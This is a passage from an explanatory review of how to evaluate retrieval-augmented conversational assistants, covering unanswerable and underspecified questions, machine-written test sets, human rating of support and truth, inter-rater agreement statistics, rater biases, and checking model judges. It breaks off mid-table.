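*MTRAG-UN* focuses on hard cases. Its 666 tasks each use one turn from a different conversation, with preference given to difficult turns. Only 8% are first turns. Rosenthal and colleagues asked for at least two unanswerable questions in every conversation, and unanswerable and partly answerable questions together make up 28% of the tasks. "Unanswerable" means that the annotator could find no relevant passage, though one may exist. Context-dependent questions are far more common than in *MTRAG*. Another 15% of tasks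 are clarifications, in which the user does not understand the last reply or disputes it, for example by objecting "it was filmed in new york". Models did worse on these than on ordinary follow-up questions.

The new category is the underspecified question, which lacks a detail needed to tell what the user means. In one example from Bondarenko and colleagues, the user asks when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, and the passages cover five seasons. "I don't know" would be a poor reply, because the documents contain the dates and the system could simply ask which season the user means. Picking a season is worse, since the reply could be true and fully supported but about the wrong season.

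Rosenthal and colleagues wrote their reference replies in three patterns, each ending with a request for the missing detail:

| Possible meanings | Reference reply |
|---|---|
| Two or three | List them, with a short answer or description for each |
| About four to eight | List them without answers |
| Many | Ask what kind of thing the user has in mind |

Raters need to know the conventions that the reference answers follow. For example, the system that Bondarenko and colleagues entered listed the dates for several seasons, when the reference answer was to ask which season the user meant. This counted as an error, although many users would have been content with the list.

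Underspecified questions also take extra work to build. Annotators either wrote a conversation that ended in one or added one to an existing conversation. The researchers then searched for passages covering several meanings of the question, had a language model draft the reply, and had people correct it. Without that extra search, the passages might cover only one meaning, and the question would no longer look ambiguous to the model.

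Some newer models handled unanswerable questions much better than the models in the 2025 *MTRAG* test. In that test, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model each scored 0.20 on such questions, where declining scores 1 and answering scores 0. On *MTRAG-UN*, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models often declined to answer. The comparison is loose because the two tests use different questions and instructions.

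Underspecified questions were hard for the models tested by Bondarenko and colleagues, even though the models were instructed to ask for more information. Qwen3-235B scored 0.57 on these questions, and five other models scored between 0.32 and 0.37. Most of these models scored above 0.75 on answerable questions. All of them date from 2025 or earlier.

### Conversations written by a model

A language model can write test conversations far faster than people. Katsis and colleagues created *MTRAG-S* by having Mixtral 8x22B, a larger version of the model that drafted the *MTRAG* replies, write 200 conversations over the same four collections.

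| | Human-written (*MTRAG*) | Machine-written (*MTRAG-S*) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 110 | 200 |
| Tasks | 842 | 1,181 |
| Turns per conversation | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Distinct passages per conversation | 16.9 | 4.6 |
| Words per question | 8.6 | 13.7 |

The machine-written questions were longer, and the conversations kept returning to the same few passages. The researchers stopped the conversations at eight turns because after that the questions became repetitive and the replies more often contained hallucinations. Attempts to generate unanswerable questions mostly failed, since the documents often contained at least a partial answer. This is a serious defect in a test of abstention, because a model loses marks for giving a partial answer to a question labeled "unanswerable", even when a passage supports that answer.

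All five models tested on both sets scored higher on an automatic measure of faithfulness with the machine-written conversations. Four gained between 0.07 and 0.10. Mixtral 8x22B, which had written those conversations, gained 0.18, rising from 0.61 to 0.79. One case is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to test a model on conversations it wrote.

Human review does not solve the problem. In the annotator study, reviewers accepted 72% of the machine-written conversations, slightly more than they accepted from the outside firm. But in the accepted conversations, they marked an average of 13.9 passages as irrelevant and 11.2 as relevant. They also could not add variety, because the review rules barred them from adding passages. Models seem more useful for parts of the job, such as drafting a reply for a person to correct, as in *MTRAG-UN*.

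### When the missing passages give the answer away

One part of the SemEval competition supplied the gold passages and asked systems only to write the reply. The organisers told entrants on IBM's *MTRAGEval* task page that they would not see which questions were answerable. But an unanswerable question has no gold passages, so the system received an empty list, which revealed that the question was unanswerable. Katsis and colleagues had also supplied gold passages in *MTRAG*, to imitate a perfect search program.

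Bondarenko and colleagues confirmed that all 97 unanswerable questions in the competition's 507-question test set came without passages. When a question had no passages, their system skipped the language models and returned "I don't have an answer." This earned full marks on all 97 and contributed about 0.23 of their winning score of 0.78. Athanasiou and colleagues, who came second, also had their system refuse whenever there were no passages. The system described in *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) came second of 38 in retrieval but 23rd of 26 in this part, which the paper attributes mainly to having no separate treatment for unanswerable questions.

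Bondarenko and colleagues deny that the shortcut explains most of their success. They note that their combination of seven models still beat the best single model on answerable questions alone. But the margin was small (0.785 to 0.782), and the single model was one of their own seven, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have ranked against other teams without the shortcut.

Recognising an unanswerable question is much harder when the search returns something. Athanasiou and colleagues built a version that ran its own searches and used three model judges to decide whether to answer. On *MTRAG*, it caught 21.8% of the unanswerable questions (12 of 55), and no variant they tried caught more than 27.3%. The judge that assessed the drafted answer tended to accept anything plausible, even when the judges that assessed the evidence had correctly rejected it.

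An empty passage list suggests that a question is unanswerable, but language models do not always abstain when given one. Without passages, Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79.4% of the competition's unanswerable questions and Qwen2.5-32B only 23.7%. A low score in this setting is therefore evidence that a model abstains too rarely, while a high score is only weak evidence that it would abstain in real use. The improvement on *MTRAG-UN* may not carry over to real use either, because Rosenthal and colleagues report those results for the setting that supplies only gold passages.

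Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding distractors, which are passages on the right subject that do not contain the answer. For "And on Mondays?", a distractor could be the museum page with the Sunday hours. *MTRAG* already had plenty of candidates, since annotators had marked about nine passages per conversation as irrelevant. Someone still has to check that no distractor answers the question. Answerable questions need distractors too, and every question should come with the same number of passages, or the system can learn to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones by counting passages.

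## Asking people whether an answer is supported and true

Raters can check a system's replies for support and for truth. Checking truth costs much more because it requires research. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, paid three linguistics students $200 each to compare 888 claims with short documents, or about 70 cents per claim for all three. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, spent about $7.50 per claim to have three professional annotators check model answers against web pages. Those answers averaged 11.3 claims, so each cost about $85 to check. Different rates of pay presumably explain some of the gap, but an evaluator on a fixed budget may still do best to check every reply for support and a random sample for truth.

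### Who rates

Crowd workers, who take short paid tasks online, are easy to recruit in large numbers but make many mistakes on tasks that involve research. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 of them judge single sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models, using any web pages they could find. Their individual judgments matched more careful raters' labels 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for a model that searched the web. But on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where the model was least confident, the crowd workers' majority view was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model. If a good model judge is available, human time is probably best spent on the sentences it is least confident about.

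Trained annotators are well suited to checking support, and their training can be short. The students in the *VISTA* study labelled seven practice examples together in an hour-long session and watched a 15-minute video. But trained annotators can still read carelessly. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) used judges trained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, and others marked a sentence as supported when the passage did not back it, perhaps because they already knew the subject.

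Domain experts cost more and take longer over each claim, so they make sense only where a layperson could not understand the evidence. Anyone can confirm that a page gives 10:00 as an opening time, but it may take a doctor to see whether a guideline supports a statement about a particular patient. A compromise is to have trained annotators do the rating and refer any claims they don't understand to an expert. The rating form in *GRACE* (2026), a test of whether models reason faithfully from documents, has a checkbox for requesting a second opinion.

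### What the raters see

To judge support in a conversation, raters need the earlier turns, the reply and the retrieved passages. Thakur and colleagues showed each judge only a sentence and the first passage cited for it, because their test used single questions and systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. This gave judges much less to read, but a sentence could count as unsupported if its evidence was in the second passage cited.

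Showing raters the reference answer speeds up their work, but they may then mark down correct replies that differ from it, or repeat its mistakes. Katsis and colleagues instead mixed the reference answers with the models' replies, unlabeled and in random order, so the raters' scores also show how good the references are.

Raters who search freely to check whether a claim is true may find different pages and reach different verdicts. Niwa and colleagues avoided this by choosing the pages in advance. A program searched the web for each claim and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, mainly those of public bodies, news organisations and companies. They left out two fact-checking sites, whose articles might reveal the verdict. All three annotators saw the same pages and recorded the passage they relied on.

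The disadvantage is that the chosen pages may not settle the question. The annotators could not settle 559 of the 1,913 claims (29%), although nearly every claim came with pages to read. A fixed set might also include the museum's old page but no newer one, and then every rater would mark "10:00" as true. Raters should therefore be free to look further, as long as they record what they find.

An evaluator who wants independent human judgments can let a model collect the evidence but should hide the model's verdict from raters. When Thakur and colleagues showed raters the verdict, 72% of human labels matched the model's, compared with 56% when they didn't, though the two groups of labels covered different questions. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied too heavily on a model's labels and confidence scores, and that their trust was more appropriate when they saw only search results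 and quotations.

### Whole replies, sentences or claims

Rating each reply as a whole is the quickest method. In *UNIDOC-BENCH* (2025), a test of question answering over PDF documents, raters label a reply "Not Factual" if it contains any claim the source doesn't support. A long reply with one wrong date gets the same label as one that is entirely invented.

Jain and colleagues used sentences because reliable correct labels were easier to collect for them than for whole replies. A sentence can still be only partly right, and Thakur and colleagues let judges choose "partial support" in such cases. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for building and testing retrieval-augmented systems, used stricter instructions. Raters marked a compound statement as unsupported if an important part of it was unsupported.

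The third option is to cut each reply into claims and judge them one by one. Lewis and colleagues did this with 227 turns from 140 conversations in four older research collections. A language model proposed the claims, and the three students corrected, deleted or added to them before labelling each one. In one conversation, the assistant remarks that it is an engineer but knows something about accounting, such as that the modern field dates from 1494. This became three claims, of which the document could confirm only the date. The final set of 888 claims had these labels:

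| Label | Meaning | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The evidence supplied backs the claim | 418 |
| Lacking evidence | The claim may be a fact, but the evidence does not settle it | 213 |
| Out of scope | The claim is an opinion, a personal experience or a conversational remark | 227 |
| Abstention | The claim expresses a refusal or a lack of knowledge | 22 |
| Contradicted | The evidence shows the claim to be wrong | 8 |

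These labels record only whether the claims were supported, since nobody checked whether they were true. The proportions are also not typical of current assistants, because the conversations are chatty and the researchers deliberately added some with abstentions and contradictions.

The result depends greatly on whether it is calculated per claim or per turn. Although 47% of the claims were verifiable, only 38 of the 227 turns (17%) contained nothing unverifiable. A headline figure therefore means little unless the unit is stated.

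The students' labels differed from the collections' original labels on 60 turns, or 26.4%. On 52 of these, the students found something unverifiable in a turn that the original raters had accepted. Of those 52 turns, 34 contained an unsupported or contradicted claim that the original raters had missed. The other 18 contained an opinion or an expression of uncertainty, so the two sets of raters may have followed different rules. On six turns, the students accepted what the original raters had marked unverifiable, because the earlier conversation made it verifiable. The last two turns contained garbled text.

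Raters probably miss less when they must give a verdict on every claim. The study does not prove this, because no comparison group rated each of the same turns as a whole under the same instructions. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that differences in instructions may explain part of the result.

Splitting a reply into claims also shows where it goes wrong. In the *MTRAG* conversation about Doctor Strange, GPT-4o listed several films that the passages mention. It also named *Avengers: Endgame*, which the passages call only the fourth Avengers film, and *Doctor Strange in the Multiverse of Madness*, which they don't mention at all. Doctor Strange does appear in both. Someone rating the whole reply would have to decide how much two true but unsupported titles should lower its score. With separate claims, the rater can mark each title as unsupported and true.

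Many claims make sense only with the earlier turns, so splitting a reply into claims can lose context. One reply in the *VISTA* study says that "the EDM-pop duo" had its breakthrough in 2014. The original label was "unverifiable", probably because the reply does not name the duo. The previous turns identify the duo as the Chainsmokers, and the document confirms the date. Whoever splits the reply must therefore put the name into the claim, and raters need the conversation to check the name.

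Sometimes the evidence for a claim is in an earlier turn. In another conversation, the assistant calls Elvis Presley the king of rock and roll, but the document for that turn covers only Michael Jackson. The automatic version of *VISTA* handles this by keeping a list of earlier claims, leaving out any that the evidence contradicted or didn't support. Human raters could follow the same rule if they rated turns in order. They could then accept claims that legitimately rely on earlier turns without accepting "two and a half hours" when it is based on an invented "9:30".

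Splitting answers into separate claims can also hide a contradiction. For example, if one claim places the assistant's brother outside the city and another places him inside it, both could be true if the assistant had two brothers. A rater needs the conversation to see that both claims are about the same brother.

The link between two claims can be wrong even when both claims are true. For example, an assistant might write that a museum opens late on Sundays because it is short of staff, when the late opening and the staff shortage are both real but unconnected. The guidelines in *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer service calls, have raters split each claim into its smallest parts, check each part, and then check the relation between them.

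Splitting a reply into separate claims can lose a refusal. When a user asked for other people's passwords, the assistant apologised and declined. The model that split this reply produced nine claims about privacy and account recovery, but none mentioned the refusal. Raters should therefore read the whole reply to judge whether the system abstained.

Finally, counting claims gives a minor detail as much weight as the answer itself. Niwa and colleagues had annotators mark how each claim related to the question. They found that 25% of claims answered it directly, 65% gave related information and 9% were irrelevant. If someone asks whether ambulances are free in Japan, a mistake about ambulances matters more than a mistake about hospital fees.

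Rating whole replies may be good enough for a test of short factual replies. Rating each claim separately is worth the extra work when replies are several sentences long, or when the evaluator needs to know what kind of error occurred.

### The scale

A yes/no question gives results that are easy to count and explain. In *GRACE*, raters choose "faithful" or "unfaithful", and if they choose "unfaithful", they select a type of error and explain it in writing. A middle option such as "partial support" is useful for sentences but less so for claims, because a rater can usually split a partly supported claim in two.

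Graded scales can record how serious an error is, but raters may rarely give low scores. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a retrieval-augmented system in commercial use, three raters scored 100 replies for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The average score was 4.78, which left little room to distinguish good replies from slightly better ones.

The wording of the grades can also obscure what went wrong. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a five-point truth scale, written for model judges, in which a 4 covers "minor inaccuracies or slightly outdated details". A judge might give "10:00" a 4 because it is only an hour off, even though a visitor who relied on it would find the doors locked.

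Raters can instead compare two replies and choose the better one. This can reveal small differences between systems, but the preferred reply may still be false or unsupported.

Katsis and colleagues used both grades and comparisons in their human evaluation of *MTRAG*. They took 20 of its conversations, five from each document collection, which gave 159 tasks. For each task, three skilled annotators saw the conversation, the relevant passages and three replies, namely the reference answer and those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They scored each reply from 1 to 4 on four qualities:

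- faithfulness
- appropriateness to the question
- naturalness
- completeness, meaning that the reply includes all the relevant information in the passages

They also compared the replies in pairs and could declare a tie, though the researchers asked them to do so sparingly. The researchers took the median of the three scores for each task. These are the averages for the 152 tasks that the passages answered at least partly:

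| Reply | Faithfulness | Appropriateness | Naturalness | Completeness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 47.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 47.4% |

The models matched the reference answers in naturalness and appropriateness but fell short in faithfulness and completeness. This supports asking about each quality separately, since a fluent reply might otherwise get a good overall score despite unsupported content. However, the raters came from the same pool of annotators who wrote the reference answers, so they may have favoured replies that followed their own conventions.

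An average score of 3.5 doesn't show how often a model made unsupported statements. It could mean that half the replies scored 4 and half scored 3, so there were many small lapses, or that five-sixths scored 4 and the rest scored 1, so one reply in six was badly unfaithful. Evaluators who use a graded scale should therefore publish how many replies received each score.

The evaluation also provides very little evidence about abstention. The table covers 152 of the 159 tasks, so at most seven were unanswerable. Raters liked Llama's replies to the unanswerable questions least, because it still tended to answer them. But with seven questions, a single reply changes the rate by 14 percentage points.

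### How many raters, and how to combine them

Evaluations usually have three to five raters per item, according to Pandita, Welty and colleagues' *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026). Adding raters corrects some mistakes. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority view raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%. But this can't correct an error that most raters share, such as trusting the museum's old page.

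An evaluator with a fixed number of ratings must choose between more raters per item and more items. Pandita and colleagues simulated this choice using existing ratings of offensive or unsafe text. For social media comments, one rating per item was enough when the measure used only the most common label, but measures of the spread of opinions needed several. For conversations rated for safety, even the most common label needed 40 raters per item. Questions about support usually have a right answer, so they should need fewer raters than questions about offence, but the simulation did not include any. Three raters per claim is a reasonable starting point for a pilot, which will show how often raters disagree.

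The obvious ways to combine ratings are the median for grades and a majority vote for labels. Both can discard the rating of the one person who noticed a problem. If two people give a reply 4 for faithfulness and a third gives it 1 after spotting an invented date, the median is 4.

Niwa and colleagues reduce this risk by giving priority to evidence. If one annotator finds a page that supports or refutes a claim and the others find nothing, the claim takes that annotator's label. If some annotators mark a claim as supported and others as refuted, the majority decides. A claim counts as impossible to evaluate only if all three say so. These rules settled 98% of the truth labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest.

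People overlook sentences in long passages, so when raters judge whether a passage supports a claim, one who can quote the supporting words should outweigh two who missed them, as long as someone checks that the quotation backs the claim. The evaluator should also keep every individual rating, since the combined label hides disagreement.

### A rating form for the museum

Suppose the assistant replies, "The museum opens at 10:00 on Sundays and is closed on Mondays." As before, the retrieved page is a year old, gives 10:00 for Sundays and does not mention Mondays. A rater could work through this form, answering questions 2 to 6 for each claim:

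| | What the rater sees | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation and reply | Does the reply tell the user that the system lacks the information? | No / Yes, and it gives no answer / Yes, but it answers anyway |
| 2 | The same, with a list of claims | Does the list state this claim correctly, and is any claim missing? | Accept / Edit / Delete / Add |
| 3 | The same, with the retrieved page | Does the page back this claim? | Yes / No, it contradicts the claim / No, it does not settle it / Cannot tell |
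| 4 | The same | Which words on the page show this? | Quotation, or "none" |
| 5 | The open web | Was this claim true on the date of the reply? | True / False / Cannot tell / Not a factual claim |
| 6 | The same | What is the evidence, and how recent is it? | Link, quotation and date |
| 7 | Everything | Should a second person look at this reply? | No / Yes, because… |

If the rater finds a current notice that gives 11:00 for Sundays but nothing about Mondays, the completed form will contain these labels:

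| Claim | Support | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| The museum opens at 10:00 on Sundays | Yes | False |
| The museum is closed on Mondays | No, the page does not settle it | Cannot tell |

The software should lock the rater's answers about support before the rater opens the web. Otherwise, a rater who has just learned that the museum opens at 11:00 may mark "10:00" as unsupported, even though the page gives that time. The form should also show the date of the reply, since answers can change over time. Niwa and colleagues judged this possible for 46% of their questions.

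"Cannot tell" has a different meaning in each part. Under support, it means the rater can't understand the page, since there is a separate option for a page that doesn't address the claim. Under truth, it means the rater searched and found no adequate evidence. Evaluators should report these cases separately. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer, which was reasonable because they were testing the raters. In a test of the assistant, the same rule would count "closed on Mondays" as false just because the museum's Monday hours are hard to find online, even though someone could check by phoning the museum.

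## Checking whether the raters can be trusted

If two people label the same answers separately, an evaluator can see how often they agree. Frequent disagreement means that the instructions are unclear or that at least one rater makes many mistakes. But raters can also agree on wrong labels. Two raters who mark everything as supported without reading the retrieved page will agree perfectly, and raters who share a weakness, such as trusting a confident reply, will make the same mistakes. An evaluator therefore needs to measure agreement and also test the raters on answers whose correct labels are known.

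### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but part of it may be due to chance. Two raters who each mark a random 95% of answers as supported will agree on about 90% of all answers.

Three common measures allow for chance. Two of them, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, share one formula:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

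Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters agree no more often than chance would produce. The two measures differ only in how they estimate chance. Suppose the first rater marks a share $a$ of the answers as supported and the second a share $b$, and let $\pi$ be the average of $a$ and $b$. With two possible labels, the estimates are:

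$$p_e^{\text{kappa}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b) \qquad\qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}} = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Kappa estimates chance agreement as the agreement that would result if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objected that this estimate can reach 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. AC1's estimate is highest, at 0.5, when both labels are equally common, and approaches zero as one label accounts for nearly all ratings.

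Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same answer, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On a graded scale, 4 against 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5.

### Why rare errors lower kappa

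Suppose two raters label 100 answers as follows:

| | Second rater: supported | Second rater: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: supported | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| First rater: unsupported | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 97 | 3 | 100 |

They agree on 95 answers, so raw agreement is 0.95. The other two measures are:

$$\text{kappa} = \frac{0.95 - (0.96 \times 0.97 + 0.04 \times 0.03)}{1 - (0.96 \times 0.97 + 0.04 \times 0.03)} = \frac{0.95 - 0.9324}{1 - 0.9324} \approx 0.26$$

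$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.95 - 2 \times 0.965 \times 0.035}{1 - 2 \times 0.965 \times 0.035} \approx \frac{0.95 - 0.0676}{1 - 0.0676} \approx 0.95$$

Alpha is also about 0.26. Kappa and alpha are low because the raters seldom agree about which answers are unsupported. Six answers got that label from at least one rater, but only one got it from both. The 94 answers that both marked as supported do little to raise kappa, because raters who use that label so often would agree on most of them by chance.

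Kappa therefore depends on a few answers. It would have been 0.48 if the raters had agreed on one more unsupported answer, and slightly below zero if they had disagreed about the only answer they both marked as unsupported.

Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calculated kappa for pairs of equally accurate raters and found that the paradox becomes noticeable once one label applies to more than about 60% of the items. AC1 stayed close to raw agreement throughout. Most answers from a good assistant are supported, so the share labeled "supported" will usually be well above 60%.

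Evaluators should not rely on AC1 alone, because it has the opposite weakness. Suppose the first rater stops reading and marks all 100 answers as supported. Agreement with the second rater rises to 0.97, and so does AC1, while kappa falls to zero. An evaluator who looked only at AC1 would judge the first rater slightly more reliable after they stopped reading.

Kappa can reveal differences in how well raters agree that AC1 barely reflects. In the *ragR* study, two people checked 131 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook against the retrieved passages. Their raw agreement was 0.954 and their AC1 was 0.948, almost the same as in the example above, but their kappa was 0.604. These figures imply that both annotators marked the same five statements as unsupported, and one of them marked six more. They therefore agreed on five of the 11 statements that at least one of them marked as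 unsupported, whereas the raters in the example agreed on one of six.

### What to report

The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any measure from it. The next most useful is the agreement on the rare label, which is twice the number of answers that both raters marked as unsupported, divided by the total number of "unsupported" labels they gave. In the example this is 2/7, meaning that only 29% of the "unsupported" labels were matched by the other rater. For "supported", the figure is 97%. The *ragR* annotators reached 10/16, or 63%, on the rare label.

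If the rating form has more than two labels, such as separate labels for contradicted and unsettled claims, the evaluator should check agreement on each one. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends this because an overall coefficient can hide a paradox within one category.

Evaluators often translate a coefficient into a word such as "moderate" or "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the usual scale for these words was made for kappa and is inappropriate for AC1. For the same set of schizoid personality disorder diagnoses by one pair of clinicians, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on that scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". Reports should therefore name the coefficient and leave out the adjective.

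If only a few answers in the sample are unsupported, no coefficient can reliably measure how well the raters agree on them. The evaluator should add more unsupported answers for both raters to label, such as ones that a model judge has flagged or that a researcher has altered. This enriched sample will test the raters better, but it can't be used to estimate how often the assistant makes errors.

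### Testing an excuse for low agreement

*The Coverage Illusion*, whose three annotators scored 100 replies from the Danish National Encyclopedia's assistant, reports a much lower alpha for faithfulness, only 0.01. Alpha was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved sources. The paper calls the low figure an artefact of ratings that cluster near the top of the scale, with an average of 4.78 out of 5. It adds that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if almost every reply received the same rating.

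Perfectly consistent annotators never disagree about a reply, so $D_o$ is zero and alpha is 1, unless every rating across all replies is identical. In that case, $D_e$ is also zero and alpha is undefined.

Suppose three annotators each give 78 replies a 5 and 22 replies a 4, for an average of 4.78. Alpha is 1 if they all give their 4s to the same 22 replies, but about zero if each picks 22 replies at random. The average is the same in both cases, so a high average alone can't explain a low alpha. In the study, two ratings of the same reply differed about as much as two ratings of different replies.

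The paper is right that an alpha of 0.01 does not prove the annotators were careless, since a few small disagreements are enough to lower alpha when ratings cluster together. Their agreement on the other two qualities suggests that they were not. Almost all the replies may also be faithful, as the paper concludes. But the ratings give little indication of which replies were less faithful, so they are a poor basis for ranking systems on faithfulness or for validating a model judge.

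However, the paper reports a correlation of 0.59 between the annotators' average faithfulness scores and those of its model judge. If alpha fairly measures one annotator's reliability, the average of three should not correlate with anything else at more than about 0.17. Perhaps one annotator was consistently stricter than the others, which would lower alpha but leave the order of the replies largely unchanged. The individual ratings would show whether this happened.

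### Errors that raters share

High agreement would not have shown that the annotators were right either, because they could all have made the same mistakes. Three studies suggest that confident wording, fluent writing and visible citations can mislead many people in the same way.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative in some replies and unsure of the topic in others. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in 1,500 replies. Hosking et al. carefully labelled 300 of these replies themselves, about 60 in each style. The table gives the share of replies with each kind of error, excluding refusals. An "inconsistency" is content that misrepresents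 the text supplied in the request, so it is close to an unsupported claim.

| Style | Factual error, crowd workers | Factual error, authors | Inconsistency, crowd workers | Inconsistency, authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

Crowd workers labeled assertive replies the most accurate and cautious ones the least, while the authors' labels put them in the opposite order. The authors knew what they were testing, and with so few replies per style, their order could be partly due to chance. But they found factual errors in assertive replies about 11 times as often as the crowd workers did, which is too large a gap to dismiss. A developer could apparently lower a measured hallucination rate just by making the assistant sound more certain.

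This would have been hard to predict from how well the raters agreed. In an earlier experiment with the same question about factual errors, Hosking and colleagues found an AC1 of 0.64, which they describe as good, though it was the lowest for any type of error. The highest was 0.94, for refusals.

Attention checks did not reveal the problem either. The researchers included some replies that a model had written for a different request. More than 97% of the time, workers rated these lower, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked these replies as less factual, although moving a reply to another request doesn't make its statements less true. They seem to have formed a general impression of each reply and let it affect their other answers.

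The second study, *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024), planted errors in answers that resembled those of a search assistant. Each of its ten questions had four versions of the answer: correct with a valid source, correct with no source, containing factual errors with an unsuitable source, and containing factual errors with no source. For example, when a user asked where to combine hiking with Malbec wine, the correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina. The false answer was Penedès in Spain, where Malbec is not produced, and it linked to a real page about wine tours there.

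Each of 96 crowd workers saw one version of each answer and rated its correctness, their confidence in its accuracy and their satisfaction with it. They could open the links. The researchers had made the errors easy to spot, but most ratings were 3 or 4 out of 4 regardless of the version. Only 11 of the workers' 960 comments mentioned an invalid source, although about 240 of the answers they rated had one.

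The paper reports its main result inconsistently. According to the text, the planted errors had no statistically significant effect on any rating, but the table gives a p-value of 0.014 for their effect on perceived correctness, below the paper's threshold of 0.05. The effect is tiny either way, since with 960 ratings that p-value corresponds to roughly half a percent of the variation in the scores.

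Workers noticed errors more easily for some questions than for others. Those who said they knew a topic rated its answers differently but were no better at telling false versions from correct ones. In a parallel test, 27 workers did notice when an answer covered only one side of a debated topic. Workers can see that flaw in the answer itself, but they need outside knowledge or the source to spot a false statement.

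In the third study, *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a website where people put questions to two unnamed assistants with web search and voted for the better reply. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks and estimated that longer replies and replies with more citations were more likely to win.

For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Replies with more supporting citations tended to win (coefficient 0.29). The coefficient was almost the same for citations to pages that were irrelevant to the claim (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

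These correlations do not prove that irrelevant links led people to vote for an answer, and the model that labelled the citations may have made mistakes. The voters were also not told to check sources, so the study is weak evidence about trained raters. It is still good evidence that votes don't measure whether the cited sources support the answer. An evaluator who wants to collect preferences can hide the links. Miroyan and colleagues did this when they compared a model with and without search on a general chat site, because they expected visible citations to bias the vote.

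An evaluator can plant errors to find out how many the raters miss. In the museum conversation, the evaluator could change "10:00" to "9:30" in 40 replies, 20 worded confidently and 20 cautiously, and mix them in with the rest. If raters catch 16 of the errors in the cautious replies but only eight in the confident ones, the true error rate is higher than the ratings suggest, and tone affects the ratings. Real errors may be subtler than planted ones, so these catch rates are probably optimistic.

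Two of the methods described earlier should also help. A rater who has to quote the supporting words can't rely on a general impression, and a list of separate claims in neutral wording removes most of the tone. None of these three studies tested either method, so planted errors are still worth including.

### Validating a model judge

An evaluator can check a model judge in much the same way as a human rater. The evaluator first draws a random sample of answers from every assistant under test. Two people label the sample without seeing the judge's labels and settle their disagreements by rechecking the evidence. The judge then labels the same answers, using instructions that nobody has adjusted to fit this sample.

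Overall agreement is a poor summary of the result, because it does not distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are unsupported, and two judges each disagree with the human labels on 69 answers:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers that the judge accepts | 60 | 35 |
| Supported answers that the judge rejects | 9 | 34 |
| Agreement with the human labels | 93.1% | 93.1% |
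| Unsupported rate that the judge reports | 4.9% | 9.9% |

Judge A misses most of the unsupported answers and reports half the true rate. Judge B is better for estimating the rate because the unsupported answers it misses are nearly offset by the supported ones it wrongly rejects, so its rate is almost correct. But those wrong rejections make up a third of all the answers it rejects. Judge A may be more useful for finding examples of errors, since 40 of the 49 answers it rejects are unsupported.

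*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also warns that a judge that accepts most answers will look accurate whenever the assistant is usually right, even if the judge can hardly tell good answers from bad ones. The more useful measure is the share of supported answers that the judge accepts minus the share of unsupported answers that it accepts. For judge A, this is 99% minus 60%, or 39 percentage points.

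*ragR* provides a real case. Its judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that had also generated the answers. The table compares the judge's verdicts on faithfulness with those of the two annotators for three document collections. The last two columns give the average share of supported statements per answer.

| Collection | Raw agreement, two people | Kappa, two people | Raw agreement, judge and people | Kappa, judge and people | Supported, by people | Supported, by judge |
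|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
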